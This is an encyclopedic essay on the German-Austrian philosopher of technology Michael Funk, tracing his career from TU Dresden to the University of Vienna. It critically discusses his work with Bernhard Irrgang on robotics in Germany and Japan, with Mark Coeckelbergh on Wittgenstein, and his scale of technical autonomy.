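# Michael Funk: a philosopher of technology in Dresden and Vienna

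## Who is Michael Funk, and how did he get from Dresden to Vienna?

Michael Funk (born 1985) is a German-trained philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, where he teaches ethics to computer science students. He writes in German and English about robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and the ethics of technology. Students in German-speaking countries are most likely to know him through *Grundlagen der Technikethik* ("Foundations of Technology Ethics"), his four-volume textbook series published by Springer. Philosophers are more likely to know what he wrote and edited with Mark Coeckelbergh, Vienna's professor of philosophy of media and technology. In *Wittgenstein as a Philosopher of Technology*, Coeckelbergh and Funk used Ludwig Wittgenstein's late writings on language to think about tools, and pointed out that philosophers of technology had seldom drawn on Wittgenstein at all.

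Philosophy of technology deals with what technology is, what kind of knowledge it involves and how it changes human life. Technology ethics is the part of applied ethics concerned with how people should build, use and limit technology. Robot and AI ethics is the ethical study of robots and AI systems, though Funk separates four meanings of the phrase in his first textbook. Technology assessment is closer to policy. Analysts systematically study a technology's likely consequences to help a parliament or a company make better decisions about it.

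Other terms come from the tradition in which Funk trained. Hermeneutics is the theory of understanding and interpretation, at first of texts and later also of actions and things. Bernhard Irrgang, who taught philosophy of technology in Dresden, developed it with Funk into a hermeneutics of technology (*Technikhermeneutik*), which treats the skilled handling of tools as a form of understanding. A carpenter who planes a board well has understood something about wood, whether or not he can explain it. Tacit knowledge is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. Perspectivity is the idea that human knowledge always combines the standpoints of "I", "you" and outside observer, within a culture. Methodical constructivism and culturalism is a German school around the philosopher Peter Janich, whose members explain scientific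 concepts by the practical actions from which people build them. They explain the concept of length, for example, by the practice of measuring. A PraeDoc is an Austrian university post for a researcher who is working on a doctorate.

### Dresden

Funk studied philosophy, German philology and history at TU Dresden, a technical university in eastern Germany. The university founded its Institute of Philosophy only in 1992. Irrgang, one of the institute's first professors, taught philosophy of technology from 1993 to 2019 and at first also headed a centre for interdisciplinary research on technology. TU Dresden's *Obituary for Prof. em. Dr. Dr. Bernhard Irrgang* (2024) credits him with helping the new humanities faculty to start working with the older science and engineering faculties. Funk therefore studied philosophy where the professor for technology had dealt with engineers from the beginning.

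He also worked there. In the biography accompanying *AI and Climate*, a conference abstract, Funk wrote that he was employed in Dresden from 2007 to 2015. According to a fuller biography in *Österreichischer Anti-Korruptionstag 2024* (2025), a conference booklet from Austria's anti-corruption bureau, the Bundesamt zur Korruptionsprävention und Korruptionsbekämpfung, he was a university assistant at the chair of philosophy of technology from 2009 to 2015. Both can be right if he held a smaller job for the first two years, perhaps a student one, since he was about 22 in 2007.

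In 2014, when the robotics book he edited with Irrgang came out, Funk was still signing as "M.A." He worked in Dresden for years but did not earn a doctorate there.

### Vienna

In February 2016 Funk took up a PraeDoc post at the chair of Philosophy of Media and Technology in Vienna's Department of Philosophy. The chair's holder, Coeckelbergh, took his doctorate in Birmingham. He has been professor in Vienna since 2015, according to the University of Vienna's *Mark Coeckelbergh*, and until 2019 he kept a part-time chair in technology and social responsibility at De Montfort University in England.

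Funk spoke on a wide range of subjects in the first year. The University of Vienna's *Talks*, a dated list of his appearances, has eleven talks for 2016, on subjects including technology in nursing care, robots in asymmetric warfare, synthetic biology, and drones in farming and urban gardening. One entry is an "academic guitar-performance" on technology, music and the cognitive sciences, which fits an old staff profile that introduces him as "a scientist, essayist and musician". He also taught in the course *Introduction to Philosophy of Technology*. The Audiothek, an online archive of philosophy lectures, has a recording of the eleventh lecture, which he gave on technology and warfare in January 2017. Coeckelbergh had given the ninth.

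Besides his assistantship, Funk was a project scientist in INBOTS ("Inclusive Robotics for a better Society"), a project under the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme. At the INBOTS conference in Pisa in October 2018, he and Coeckelbergh spoke on autonomy, responsibility and risk as basic concepts in robot ethics. *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics* (Funk and Coeckelbergh, 2020), a seven-page paper from the same conference, covers only autonomy.

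The university's record for that short paper lists two affiliations, the Department of Philosophy and the Research Group Cooperative Systems, which is part of the University of Vienna's Faculty of Computer Science. The record is an early sign of Funk's next move, but it is weak evidence of when he made it, because someone may have added the second affiliation later. His co-authors are better evidence. His publication list, the University of Vienna's *Publications*, includes two articles with the computer scientists Peter Reichl and Christopher Frauenberger, both in the media-education journal *Medienimpulse*. The first, from 2020, is about what the ethics of digital education can learn from ecological responsibility, and the second, from 2021, is about the internet as a public sphere. Funk was therefore working with computer scientists while he was still, by his own dates, employed in philosophy.

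Those dates put him at the philosophy chair from 2016 to 2021 and at the Faculty of Computer Science after that. His title there varies with the source. Funk called himself a "senior scientist" in 2024, which in Austria is an academic post below the rank of professor. His biography in the anti-corruption bureau's booklet lists him as "Universitätsassistent" (university assistant), but the printed programme a few pages earlier lists him as "Professor für Informatik und Gesellschaft" (professor of computer science and society). The professorship is almost certainly a mistake. Funk runs a lecture course called "Informatik und Gesellschaft", and whoever drew up the programme probably mistook the course title for the name of a professorship.

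The website of Coeckelbergh's group at the University of Vienna now lists Funk as a former team member, but his outdated profile there still describes him as a PraeDoc with a thesis in progress. Book databases are even less reliable, because several authors are called Michael Funk. The bookseller Menrva Books' page *Michael Funk* lists his work on robot ethics alongside a book on European antitrust law in the car trade and an engineering study of how much torsion a shaft-hub joint can bear. The university's publication list is a more reliable place to check whether a title is his.

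### The doctorate

Funk spent eight years in Dresden, but his doctorate in philosophy is from the University of Vienna, according to his own 2024 biography. A biography from the Bundesamt zur Korruptionsprävention und Korruptionsbekämpfung adds that he passed with distinction and earned the degree during his years at the philosophy department, before he moved to computer science. He therefore probably finished by about 2021. Neither biography gives the exact year or the final title of the thesis.

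The project changed along the way. The University of Vienna's *Michael Funk*, a profile on the philosophy group's site, lists the working title "Social Robotics and Paleoanthropology - Methodology and Epistemology of Transdisciplinary Research". Another University of Vienna profile with the same name, on the site of a project about young people and media, lists "Philosophy of Technology as Transdisciplinary Task: Epistemic and Methodic Investigations". Neither profile is dated, but the one with the broader title is probably later because it also mentions INBOTS.

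Social robotics is the building of robots that deal with people, and palaeoanthropology is the study of early humans from their fossils and tools. The pairing is odd, but a lecture that Funk gave in a cognitive science series in November 2016, "Hand Axe Meets Voice Acts", suggests that he meant to bring the oldest tools and human speech into one account. Both fields also need natural scientists or engineers to work with people who study minds and cultures, which would make them good test cases for a thesis about method. In the other version, the title no longer mentions the test cases, and philosophy of technology itself has become the transdisciplinary task. Transdisciplinary research crosses the borders between disciplines and, on most definitions, also involves people from outside the universities. It is unclear how much of either plan went into the thesis he submitted.

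Funk continued to work on the question of method after his thesis. At the conference AI and the Planet in Crisis in September 2024, he discussed climate research alongside AI regulation. Climate research already combines computer models and natural science with the study of human cultures, and AI regulation connects law with economics, politics, engineering practice and ethics. He planned to distinguish transdisciplinary from interdisciplinary work, give examples from the two fields, and then ask how far the ethics of technology is itself transdisciplinary. He ended by claiming that transdisciplinary skills are very close to ethical wisdom and that ethics requires them.

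It is easy to agree that ethics needs the skill of integrating disciplines, because someone who judges an AI system with no idea how engineers built it or which laws apply to it will often judge badly. It is much harder to accept that this skill comes close to wisdom, since a capable manager can get climatologists, lawyers and programmers to work together smoothly towards a bad end. Funk could answer that real integration includes judgement about ends, but then the skill would resemble wisdom only because he had defined it that way. His abstract is too short to show whether he means this.

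### Teaching

His teaching is now almost entirely about technology and its ethics. The University of Vienna's staff directory lists three courses. Computer Science and Society, a lecture with exercises, ran every semester from summer 2024 to summer 2026. Applied Ethics and Technology Assessment, a proseminar (a small introductory seminar), ran each summer in that period. AI Ethics, also a lecture with exercises, first appears in summer 2025 and is listed again for summer 2026.

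The courses and textbooks seem to be parts of one project. The proseminar shares its German name, *Angewandte Ethik und Technikbewertung*, with the second volume of the Springer series, and the other volumes also cover AI ethics and computers and society. *Technikbewertung* literally means the evaluation of technology, so the German title emphasizes judging a technology more than the English one, which suggests forecasting its effects.

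Funk also lectures regularly at other universities. In December 2023, for example, he gave a session on the ethics of AI, "Mehr als Guidelines" ("More than guidelines"), in a lecture series at the University of Innsbruck. That session is missing from the Vienna list of talks, which has no entries between October 2018 and May 2024. The gap is probably due to incomplete records rather than a break from giving talks.

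### Prosecutors, officials and the tablet question

The list resumes in 2024, with seven talks within five months. Some were for colleagues, such as an August talk on personal knowledge (Polanyi's phrase) in social robotics. Others were for people with practical decisions to make about AI. On 20 September he spoke to specialists in media education about good AI "from the viewpoint of computer science", though his doctorate is in philosophy. Five days later he spoke about AI, ethics and criminal law to public prosecutors at their 33rd forum. In his title, he asked where we stand, where we have to go and what we need.

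On 15 May 2024, Funk sat on a panel about the effects of AI on democracy and society at the Austrian anti-corruption day, held at the Josephinum in Vienna. About 150 people from public administration, non-governmental organisations and the media attended the event. The other panellists were Verena Dorner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, the computer scientist Peter Knees and Helmut Leopold of the Austrian Institute of Technology. Leopold thought that open-source software could strengthen democracy because it lets people produce their own analyses. Knees was more worried that people would let themselves be persuaded that democracy is obsolete.

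According to the Bundesamt zur Korruptionsprävention und Korruptionsbekämpfung, Funk argued that it is not enough to confront school pupils with "tablets and other gadgets". He said they first need room to learn analogue cultural techniques, a German expression for basic skills such as reading, writing and arithmetic, so that society is resilient in a crisis. The historian Philipp Blom had similarly argued in his keynote that only people with both feet in the analogue world can deal responsibly with the digital one.

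The view suits someone who trained in the hermeneutics of technology. If handling a pencil is a way of understanding, a child who skips it misses that understanding as well as neat handwriting. The point about resilience is also sensible, since people who can write and calculate without a device can carry on when devices fail, but it only shows that children should learn these skills at some stage. Whether they have to learn them before using a tablet or can do so alongside it is an empirical question, and the bureau's short account of the panel contains no evidence on it.

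## What did he work on with Bernhard Irrgang in Dresden?

The idea that a child comes to understand something by handling a pencil goes back to Irrgang. Funk summed up his teacher's theory of mind in *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (Funk and Irrgang, 2014), which they edited together. The theory's central claim is that having a mind is a matter of competence rather than consciousness. Irrgang starts from people who can already walk, cook or mend a pump, and holds that thinking grows out of abilities like these, whereas René Descartes started from a thinking "I" that could doubt whether it had a body.

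He calls what such people know *Umgangswissen*, or "handling knowledge". It is close to Polanyi's tacit knowledge but puts more weight on tools. People acquire it by handling a thing, and the test is whether they handle it successfully.

If success is the measure of understanding, hermeneutics can apply to more than texts. Funk thought philosophers had limited it to texts for a bad reason. He argued that when the natural sciences and engineering became independent in the nineteenth century, philosophers retreated to interpreting texts, which left them with little to say to people who build robots. He and Irrgang wanted the hermeneutics of technology to close that gap. Funk drew on the philosopher Hans Poser, who pointed out that an engineer looking for a concrete solution has to understand what is unique about a particular situation, a skill that people usually credit to the humanities.

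Irrgang had already applied these ideas to robots in a 2008 paper, *Intersubjectivity, "Other Intelligences" and the Philosophical Constitution of the Human-Robotics-Interaction*. He saw no fundamental difference between an automatic loom and a humanoid robot. In both cases, engineers have taken the part of a human skill that an observer can describe and built it into a mechanism. The machine then carries out an action, but there is no one in it who acts. It behaves within a "frame" that technicians supply, whereas a person acts within a "horizon", which depends on where she stands and what she can make sense of from there. Irrgang thought that animals have a first-person perspective but that robots have no perspective at all.

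### The 2010 conference and the book

In *Haben Pflegeroboter eine Seele?* (2010) ("Do care robots have a soul?"), a TU Dresden news item from the week before the conference, Funk said the idea for it arose because the debate about using robots had almost entirely left out culture, although Germany and Japan were among the leading countries in robotics. Irrgang organised the event with Kohji Ishihara, a Tokyo philosopher working on robot ethics, according to Ishihara's *2010 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, the Japanese database of research grants. The Fritz Thyssen Foundation, Ishihara's grant and the University of Tokyo Center for Philosophy (UTCP) supported it.

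The workshop took place on 11 and 12 November 2010. The preface to the book gives the location as TU Dresden, but UTCP's *International Workshop "Future of Robotics in Germany and Japan"* (2010) lists a room at the Hochschule für Technik und Wirtschaft, another university in Dresden. TU Dresden was probably the organiser and the Hochschule the venue.

The book followed in February 2014 as volume 5 of Irrgang's series Dresden Philosophy of Technology Studies. It is free to read because a group of libraries paid for open access. Most of its twelve contributions grew out of the conference lectures. Ishihara traces a "synthetic approach" in Japanese robotics, the attempt to understand people by building robots. He lists many possible reasons why humanoids came mainly from Japan and does not choose among them. A laboratory at Waseda University had a full-scale humanoid by 1973, while engineers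 at General Electric in the United States were building machines to extend human strength. Michael Decker, who works on technology assessment in Karlsruhe, writes about service robots, and other contributions cover manga, music robots and the design of robot faces.

Mark Coeckelbergh, then at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, also has a chapter. Funk therefore knew the work of his future boss in Vienna well before he moved there, and by 2013 the two had published together on musical gestures.

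The contributors to Funk and Irrgang's volume disagree about the question that prompted the conference. Walther Zimmerli, who gave the opening talk, thinks globalisation has more or less ended the cultural difference, at least in car factories, where Volkswagen and Toyota have adopted each other's methods. Coeckelbergh doubts there was ever much difference to explain. He cites one survey in which Japanese respondents were less enthusiastic about robots than the stereotype suggests, and another that found similar attitudes among university staff in Japan and the United States. He sees the usual stories about Shinto spirits and friendly manga robots as ways people interpret themselves rather than as causes.

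Funk takes a position between them. He argues that the physics and engineering of robots are the same everywhere, but "the way we handle robots is not globalized." Someone with an animist background may treat a robot as a being with a soul and not find this irrational. Funk also quotes a Japanese researcher's warning that a shortage of young workers might explain Japan's enthusiasm for robots better than religion does. His distinction between building and handling robots is useful, but he has no data on how people in the two countries handle them. The surveys that Coeckelbergh cites are evidence against a large difference.

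### Six perspectives and five forms of knowledge

In his own chapter, "Humanoid Robots and Human Knowing", Funk asks whether a robot that looks like a person also knows things as a person does. He answers no, and his reasons depend on two lists.

One is a list of six perspectives, made up of the singular and plural forms of "I", "you" and the outside observer. The plural of "I" is a person's own culture, with its language, gestures and values, and the plural of "you" is a foreign culture. The plural of the observer is whatever people take to hold across cultures, such as the laws of nature or an ethical argument, along with the legal and political organisations and the technology assessment that apply them.

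Irrgang had identified the plural of "you" with institutions, such as a court or a ministry that a person faces as a counterpart. Funk instead moves institutions to the observer's side and keeps the plural "you" for other cultures. The change makes sense for a book about Germany and Japan, since Irrgang's version has no obvious place for the foreign culture. It also fits the idea that a court should judge without taking sides. But the border between institutions and cultures is less firm than Funk's correction suggests, because courts and ministries belong to particular countries too, and his own conclusion calls for an institutional framework within both the home culture and the transcultural perspective.

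The other list has five forms of knowledge: bodily movement, perception, emotion, propositions (knowledge that people can state in sentences) and philosophical reflection. Funk hypothesizes that people combine these whenever they act. A person does something, sees how others respond and adjusts, always within a culture and a particular situation. He thinks that a robot, as seen by an external observer, has at most the propositional form. Anyone who credits a robot with human knowledge must therefore believe that human knowledge consists only of propositions.

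He illustrates this with Beethoven's Moonlight Sonata. A reader of the score sees four sharps, which could mean E major or C-sharp minor. The context and the first octave in the left hand show that the first movement is in C-sharp minor, a fact the reader can state before anyone plays a note. Another kind of interpretation begins when a pianist touches a key and feels its weight push back. The pianist can't put everything the hands do into words. A student learns much of this by sitting beside a teacher, watching and copying hand movements, perhaps without either of them speaking. The student is the "I" and the teacher, whose gestures correct the student, is the "you". The tradition of piano playing is the culture around them both.

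This is a convincing account of learning an instrument, but as an argument about machines it depended on how people built them in 2014. If engineers have to write a skill down before a robot can have it, a robot can't have a skill that nobody can write down. However, a neural network can learn to grasp objects without anyone putting the skill into sentences, and the numbers inside it are no more a set of propositions about grasping than the pianist's muscles are a set of propositions about Beethoven. Funk can still deny that the network *knows* anything, but no longer on the ground that machines have only propositional knowledge.

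Another chapter in the book describes something surprisingly close to his piano lesson. The engineers Jorge Solis and Atsuo Takanishi describe a flute-playing robot at Waseda University that a musician teaches by tilting an instrument. In their trial, the musician assigned three notes to three angles, and the robot then switched to performing and played whichever note matched the tilt. Six players of different levels tried the system, and the experienced ones rated its responsiveness lower than the beginners did. A human "you" does teach the robot by gesture here, but the robot learns only which note goes with each of three angles. The trial therefore supports Funk's low opinion of the robots of his day but provides little evidence about later ones.

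### The human-robot mirror

Funk thinks that robots change human knowledge. Unlike a hand axe, a robot can answer when people talk to it. He calls the effect a "human-robot mirror". A robot comes close to being a "you", as another human is, but doesn't fully become one. Funk calls it a "quasi-other", a term he borrows from Coeckelbergh and the American philosopher Don Ihde. People who live with such machines may come to move, perceive and perhaps feel differently, and they will need new skills for dealing with them.

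He sets this in a long history. When early farmers bred livestock, their way of life changed their genes, and some populations became able to digest milk as adults. He suggests that robots are a new part of the same loop between culture and biology. The milk example shows that tools and habits can affect bodies, but that change took many generations, so it is poor evidence for what robots will do soon. The claim about skills is much easier to defend, because it requires only that people adapt to whatever they regularly talk to.

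Funk concludes that robots will "enhance and shape but not replace human knowing". The claim that they will not replace it is harder to defend, and he supports it with an argument from Peter Janich, the philosopher behind methodical culturalism.

### Can a designer foresee the unforeseeable?

Funk quotes Janich, who argues that no one could design a robot to be an equivalent replacement for a creative human being.

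1. Creative human action includes sensible, goal-directed responses to incidents that nobody could foresee.
2. A machine that replaced such action like for like would have to respond just as sensibly to such incidents.
3. To design that machine, someone would have to foresee the incidents and the right responses to them.
4. Nobody can foresee the unforeseeable.
5. So nobody can design that machine.

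The conclusion follows from the premises. The claim about creative action is hard to dispute, and the claim about foresight is true by definition, so whether the argument succeeds depends on whether a designer has to foresee the incidents.

This is true of some machines. Zimmerli describes a laser welding arm that workers "teach" by guiding it through a movement a few times, after which it repeats the movement. If a part arrives in the wrong place, the arm cannot respond correctly unless someone has provided for that case. But designers can also build a procedure for finding responses without specifying the responses themselves. Irrgang's chapter contains an example, though he uses it for another purpose. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Kasparov found its play inventive and intuitively right. Its programmers had not foreseen the positions on the board, but they had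 written a method for searching through moves that produced good replies to them.

Chess has fixed rules, so a defender of Janich could say that the programmers had at least foreseen every *kind* of incident. That defence is weaker for systems that learn, because their developers choose a way of adjusting the system to examples and have no list of the tasks it will be given. Programmers now ask language models for software that nobody at the companies training them had imagined, and they often get code that works. The models also fail in ways that nobody predicted, which is a good reason for caution in a hospital or a power station. But Janich argued that such a design is impossible. Unreliability is a much weaker charge, and people also respond badly to some surprises.

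Medical schools train surgeons who will one day meet emergencies that none of their teachers foresaw, so teachers can pass on the ability to cope without foreseeing every incident. Janich would presumably reply that the school educates people who can already think, while the engineer starts from nothing. That may be an important difference between people and machines, but the argument about foresight was meant to establish such a difference without assuming it.

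Funk's chapter contains the material for a better reply. Directly after Janich, he quotes Irrgang's remark that robots have no perspectivity. Later he grants that a robot can "act" in the sense that an observer may describe its movements as actions. But in his view it lacks *Vollzug*, the carrying out of an action by an "I" in answer to a "you" and within a culture. He writes that a robot could sit at the piano and simulate a piece, but could not interpret the score creatively with a personal articulation. On this reading, his claim is about having a perspective, so no performance by a machine, however good, could refute it.

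The reply saves the claim, but Funk would have to drop Janich's argument, which was about whether a machine could do the work, because he would now be allowing that it might. "Robots cannot replace human creativity" would also be a narrower claim than it sounds. A film studio that wants usable music, and does not care whether anyone meant it, could replace its composer with a machine without contradicting Funk. His further remark that replacement was far from the technical state of the art would no longer matter.

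He would also need an independent reason for denying machines a perspective, and the one Irrgang gives is weak. Irrgang argues that a computer only simulates behaviour as an observer sees it, and so cannot have a first-person perspective. But the dispute is about whether a system built to simulate observed behaviour might come to have one. In the same paper, Irrgang says that people can only attribute mental states to other people, animals or machines, not describe them. If so, denying a robot a perspective is also an attribution. Irrgang says there are plausible grounds for it, and he may have good ones, but he cannot treat it as an observed fact about robots.

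Funk's own scheme also makes it unclear from which of his six perspectives it is true that robots have no souls. He says that a believer in spirits can take a robot's soul for granted without being irrational, and that this might look irrational only from the standpoint of modern science. If the claim that robots have no souls is true from the observer's perspective, Funk is relying on a standpoint that he elsewhere considers too narrow to capture human knowing.

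### Mozart, Beethoven and responsibility

Funk discusses the piano again in "Mozart to Robot", which he wrote for the same volume with the musicologist Jörg Jewanski. They ask what robots might do to music and look for answers in older machines. Mozart composed for a mechanical clock because he needed money. He told his wife that the work bored him and that the little pipes sounded childish, yet the pieces were good enough for Beethoven to copy one out. Conlon Nancarrow, an American composer who moved to Mexico, chose the player piano because it freed him from the limits of human players. According to the chapter, a virtuoso can play about 15 notes a second and a player piano up to 100.

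The best example is the first movement of Beethoven's sonata opus 31, number 2. In one passage he doubles the upper line in octaves. When the passage returns, the keyboards of his day were too short for it, so he kept within their range and raised the tension through the harmony instead, with a more intense result. Funk and Jewanski infer that the limits of musical robots might prompt good ideas too, and that the creativity will come from the people who use them. The Beethoven case supports the point about limits, but it gives less support to the point about creativity, because his piano could not generate phrases, and a robot that did so would play a different role in making music. Funk kept to the theme for some time. PhilArchive, an online index of philosophy, lists a chapter of his from 2015 on sensory knowledge "between genetics and classical music".

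By then he was also arguing with Coeckelbergh in public. At a conference on social robots in Aarhus in August 2014, Coeckelbergh gave a paper on self-driving cars, published as Coeckelbergh (2014), *Responsibility, Robots, and Humans*. Funk was on the panel that discussed it and turned some of his comments into a short reply, *Robots and Responsibility*, for the same proceedings.

Irrgang had already written in 2008 that when a robot does harm, the responsible party is the programmer who created its pattern of action and built it in. That is reasonable for a loom or a welding arm, but harder to apply to a car that has learned to drive from examples, because no programmer wrote the particular pattern that led to a crash. Someone may still be responsible for negligence, such as training the car badly or putting it on the road too early, but proving that takes more than finding out who wrote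 the program.

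## What did he write and edit with Mark Coeckelbergh's group in Vienna?

In Vienna, Funk and Coeckelbergh worked together mainly on Wittgenstein. Funk had already published a German chapter on Wittgenstein's philosophy of technology in a 2010 volume on *Technikhermeneutik*, and Irrgang had drawn on a reading of Wittgenstein for his own account of technical practice. In 2018, Coeckelbergh and Funk published a long article on Wittgenstein in the journal *Human Studies*. It contains an argument, but they divided it into acts and scenes like a play because they think Wittgenstein performed philosophy more than he presented arguments.

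Coeckelbergh and Funk begin with Wittgenstein's claim in the *Philosophical Investigations* that words get their meaning from use. A builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings one. The sound counts as an order only because of the work the two are doing together. Wittgenstein called language together with such activities a "language game", and the wider way of living around it a "form of life". He also compared words to the tools in a toolbox, such as a hammer and a pot of glue, which have very different functions. Coeckelbergh and Funk reverse the comparison and argue that tools, like words, have their functions only within activities that people share.

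The function of a word processor, for example, is to produce text. In a culture without writing, someone could still press the keys and see shapes appear, but nobody there could recognise this as writing. Besides knowing which key does what, the user relies on spelling, on kinds of text such as the academic article, and on there being people who read.

Much of this knowledge is tacit. Wittgenstein contrasted knowing the height of Mont Blanc, which is easy to state, with knowing how a clarinet sounds. Coeckelbergh and Funk think this shared know-how also answers the sceptic. Descartes had answered doubt by appealing to his thinking "I". Wittgenstein instead pointed out that people who doubt one thing leave others undoubted, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. For example, a scientist who questions a result does not question whether the apparatus is in front of her.

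### What "transcendental" means here

Coeckelbergh and Funk call forms of life "transcendental". The word comes from Immanuel Kant, who asked what makes experience possible. Part of his answer was space and time, which he thought every human mind brings to experience. Coeckelbergh and Funk also look for conditions of possibility, but they find them in shared practices, which differ between cultures and change over time. In Wittgenstein's example, a person can intend to play chess only if the game exists.

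They also use the electric guitar as an example. Many early players brought the habits of classical musicians to it. Younger players then developed their own styles, along with ways of dressing and talking, and these styles shaped what later musicians could do.

The guitar example shows that the conditions can change, but it also weakens the word "transcendental". Moving a piece only *counts* as a chess move because of the rules of chess. Punk might not have existed without early rock and roll, but a historian can describe that connection without Kant. *Does an Ontic Whole Exist?* (2022), a commentary on Coeckelbergh's use of the idea, contains a similar complaint that he seems to use the word mainly as a rhetorical way to distance himself from postphenomenology, Don Ihde's approach to how people relate to the world through technology. This seems fair for the guitar but too harsh for chess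 and the word processor, where he makes a substantive claim about what counts as an action.

In the same article, Coeckelbergh and Funk doubted that talking robots could play language games in the full sense, because the robots' speech rested mainly on syntax, although they added that this was not an either-or question. They explained computers' difficulty with translation in a related way, saying that algorithms work with explicit knowledge, while people learn a language implicitly, by taking part in a culture. The objection to Funk's 2014 claim about propositional knowledge applies here too, because computers now translate well after training on huge amounts of human-written text. Wittgenstein thought people learn language in roughly this way, from its use. Coeckelbergh and Funk could reply that a child learns "slab" while someone is fetching slabs, whereas a language model is trained only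 on the words. The dispute is then about how much of an activity the text captures, which a distinction between syntax and meaning does not settle.

They disagree with Wittgenstein on ethics. He wrote that philosophy "leaves everything as it is", and they think this view becomes dangerous once engineers design machines that talk to children. They side with the political theorist Langdon Winner, who asked what kind of world people are making when they make things work.

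### Colour as a skill

Funk wrote *Repeatability and Methodical Actions in Uncertain Situations* (2018) alone, for the journal *Techné*. Its main source is *Remarks on Colour*, which Wittgenstein wrote in the last years of his life. Its worked example is how researchers interpret images. Samuel Pedziwiatr summarised the argument in a review for *Autonomie und Unheimlichkeit* (Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues, 2020), a volume of a German yearbook on the philosophy of technology.

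Funk interprets colours as skills that people use when they act, rather than as things. Two people can share the concept "white" because they can repeat the actions that produce a standard case of it. For example, a laboratory makes a reference sample of "pure" white, and others can make their own in the same way and compare the two. Funk treats successful repetition as a practical test of truth.

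This matters for images because many researchers never see their objects directly. The colours in a picture from a microscope or a space telescope often depend on choices by whoever processed the data. If Funk is right, a person who interprets such a picture needs to be able to repeat the steps that produced it and describe what it shows in words that colleagues use the same way. He thinks Ihde, who studies how scientists "read" the world through instruments, underestimates the role of language.

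Repetition is a better test for colour words than for images. If everyone matches paint to the same sample and agrees, there is little room for error in calling it "white". But a biologist with a faulty dye can produce the same misleading spot in a hundred pictures of a cell. To find the mistake, she needs a method that does not depend on the dye. Funk could count that among his "methodical actions", but he could no longer rely on repeatability alone as the test.

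Pedziwiatr praised the special issue in which the essay appeared as impressive evidence of a new interest in Wittgenstein among philosophers of technology. He said the essays by Funk, Winner and Alfred Nordmann dealt most directly with Wittgenstein's place in the field.

The contributors disagree about whether Wittgenstein was a philosopher of technology. Nordmann thinks the early Wittgenstein definitely was not, because the *Tractatus* is about representing the world and leaves out making things and intervening in it. Thomas Raleigh argues that Wittgenstein used technical examples mainly to illustrate and criticise mechanical pictures of the mind. If Raleigh is right, the toolbox is an illustration, and there is no forgotten philosophy of technology to recover. Coeckelbergh and Funk admit to going beyond Wittgenstein. They can answer that they are building a philosophy of technology from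 his materials, which is a good answer but means that the philosophy is theirs and not his.

Pedziwiatr's other reservation is that Wittgenstein's literary executors compiled many of his books after his death, and the remarks often lost their original context. So he wants philosophers of technology to work more with the manuscripts. He does not direct this at Funk in particular, but *Remarks on Colour* is one of the posthumous books.

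### Editing and organising

The special issue grew out of a workshop that Funk organised at the University of Vienna on 13 March 2017, where he also spoke on Wittgenstein and the grammar of jazz improvisation. He edited the issue with Coeckelbergh and Stefan Koller. It contains the editors' nine-page introduction, *Wittgenstein and Philosophy of Technology* (Coeckelbergh, Funk and Koller, 2018), and eight essays, two each on politics, method, society and cognition.

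Robophilosophy 2018, held in Vienna from 14 to 17 February, was a much bigger job. It was the third in a series of conferences on the philosophy of social robots that researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark had started, and the first held outside Aarhus. Coeckelbergh, Janina Loh and Funk signed the welcome in the programme, *Envisioning Robots in Society* (University of Vienna, 2018). Two Aarhus philosophers, Johanna Seibt and Marco Nørskov, were co-organisers. The programme has ten keynotes, fourteen workshops and eleven sessions, on subjects including war, care for old people and self-driving cars. The economist Guy Standing spoke about insecure work, and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro about his interactive robots. Funk and the engineer Bernhard Dieber ran a workshop called "Yumi in Action!", which they billed as a robot performance.

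The same five organisers edited the proceedings. According to the *Robophilosophy 2018* record in dblp, a computer science bibliography, Funk also co-wrote three of the contributions. He wrote one of them, "Bismarck 4.0", a thought experiment about pacifism in cyberspace, with Dieber and the Vienna computer scientist Peter Reichl. He was therefore working with Reichl by 2018, two years before their first article on digital education.

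The University of Vienna lists the *Zeitschrift für praktische Philosophie*, a German-language journal of practical philosophy, under "Publication peer-review" in Funk's activities for 2016. He therefore assessed work for the journal, but the entry isn't evidence that he edited it.

### Autonomous robots and autonomous people

Engineers usually call a robot autonomous if it works without remote control, whereas Kant called people autonomous because he thought they could freely give themselves the moral law they act on. In their short INBOTS paper, Funk and Coeckelbergh warn that using one word for both can lead people to draw conclusions about a machine's responsibility or moral standing from a description of what it does, although no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

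*Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007) had already drawn this distinction between performing tasks independently and what philosophers mean by autonomy. In their purely conceptual paper, Funk and Coeckelbergh add a scale of six forms of tool, sorted by where the energy, the movement and the control come from.

| Form of tool | What people still contribute |
|---|---|
| Handcraft, such as a hand axe | Energy, movement and control |
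| Machine and automat (two forms), such as a weaving machine | Solving problems, setting aims, monitoring |
| Embedded technical autonomy | Setting aims and monitoring, while the tool copes with some surprises |
| Technical semi-autonomy | Monitoring and stepping in, while the tool sets some aims of its own |
| Autonomy | Nothing, but no such tool exists |

Their example of semi-autonomy is a household robot whose user keeps forgetting his door key. The robot records this in the user's profile and starts playing memory games with him without being told to. The example also shows why both meanings matter, since the more the robot decides by itself, the more reason there is to ask whether the user wanted the training.

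Funk and Coeckelbergh insist that technical and human autonomy differ in kind, but the top of the scale is hard to square with this. They reach the last form by adding more and more human capacities to a tool, and they suggest that "tool" might then be the wrong word. If enough added functions can turn a tool into something else, the difference looks like one of degree. Otherwise, the last form does not belong on the scale. Gransche (2024), in *Normgiving Technology?*, advises keeping the levels of meaning apart and not trying to correct how people speak, which avoids the difficulty.

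The scale is based on the methodical constructivism of Janich's school, which Funk and Albrecht Fritzsche set out in a 2021 chapter on engineering practice for *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Engineering*. People know what it is to decide something for themselves long before they encounter a robot, so this approach starts with the everyday word and holds that the engineer's use of it needs explaining.

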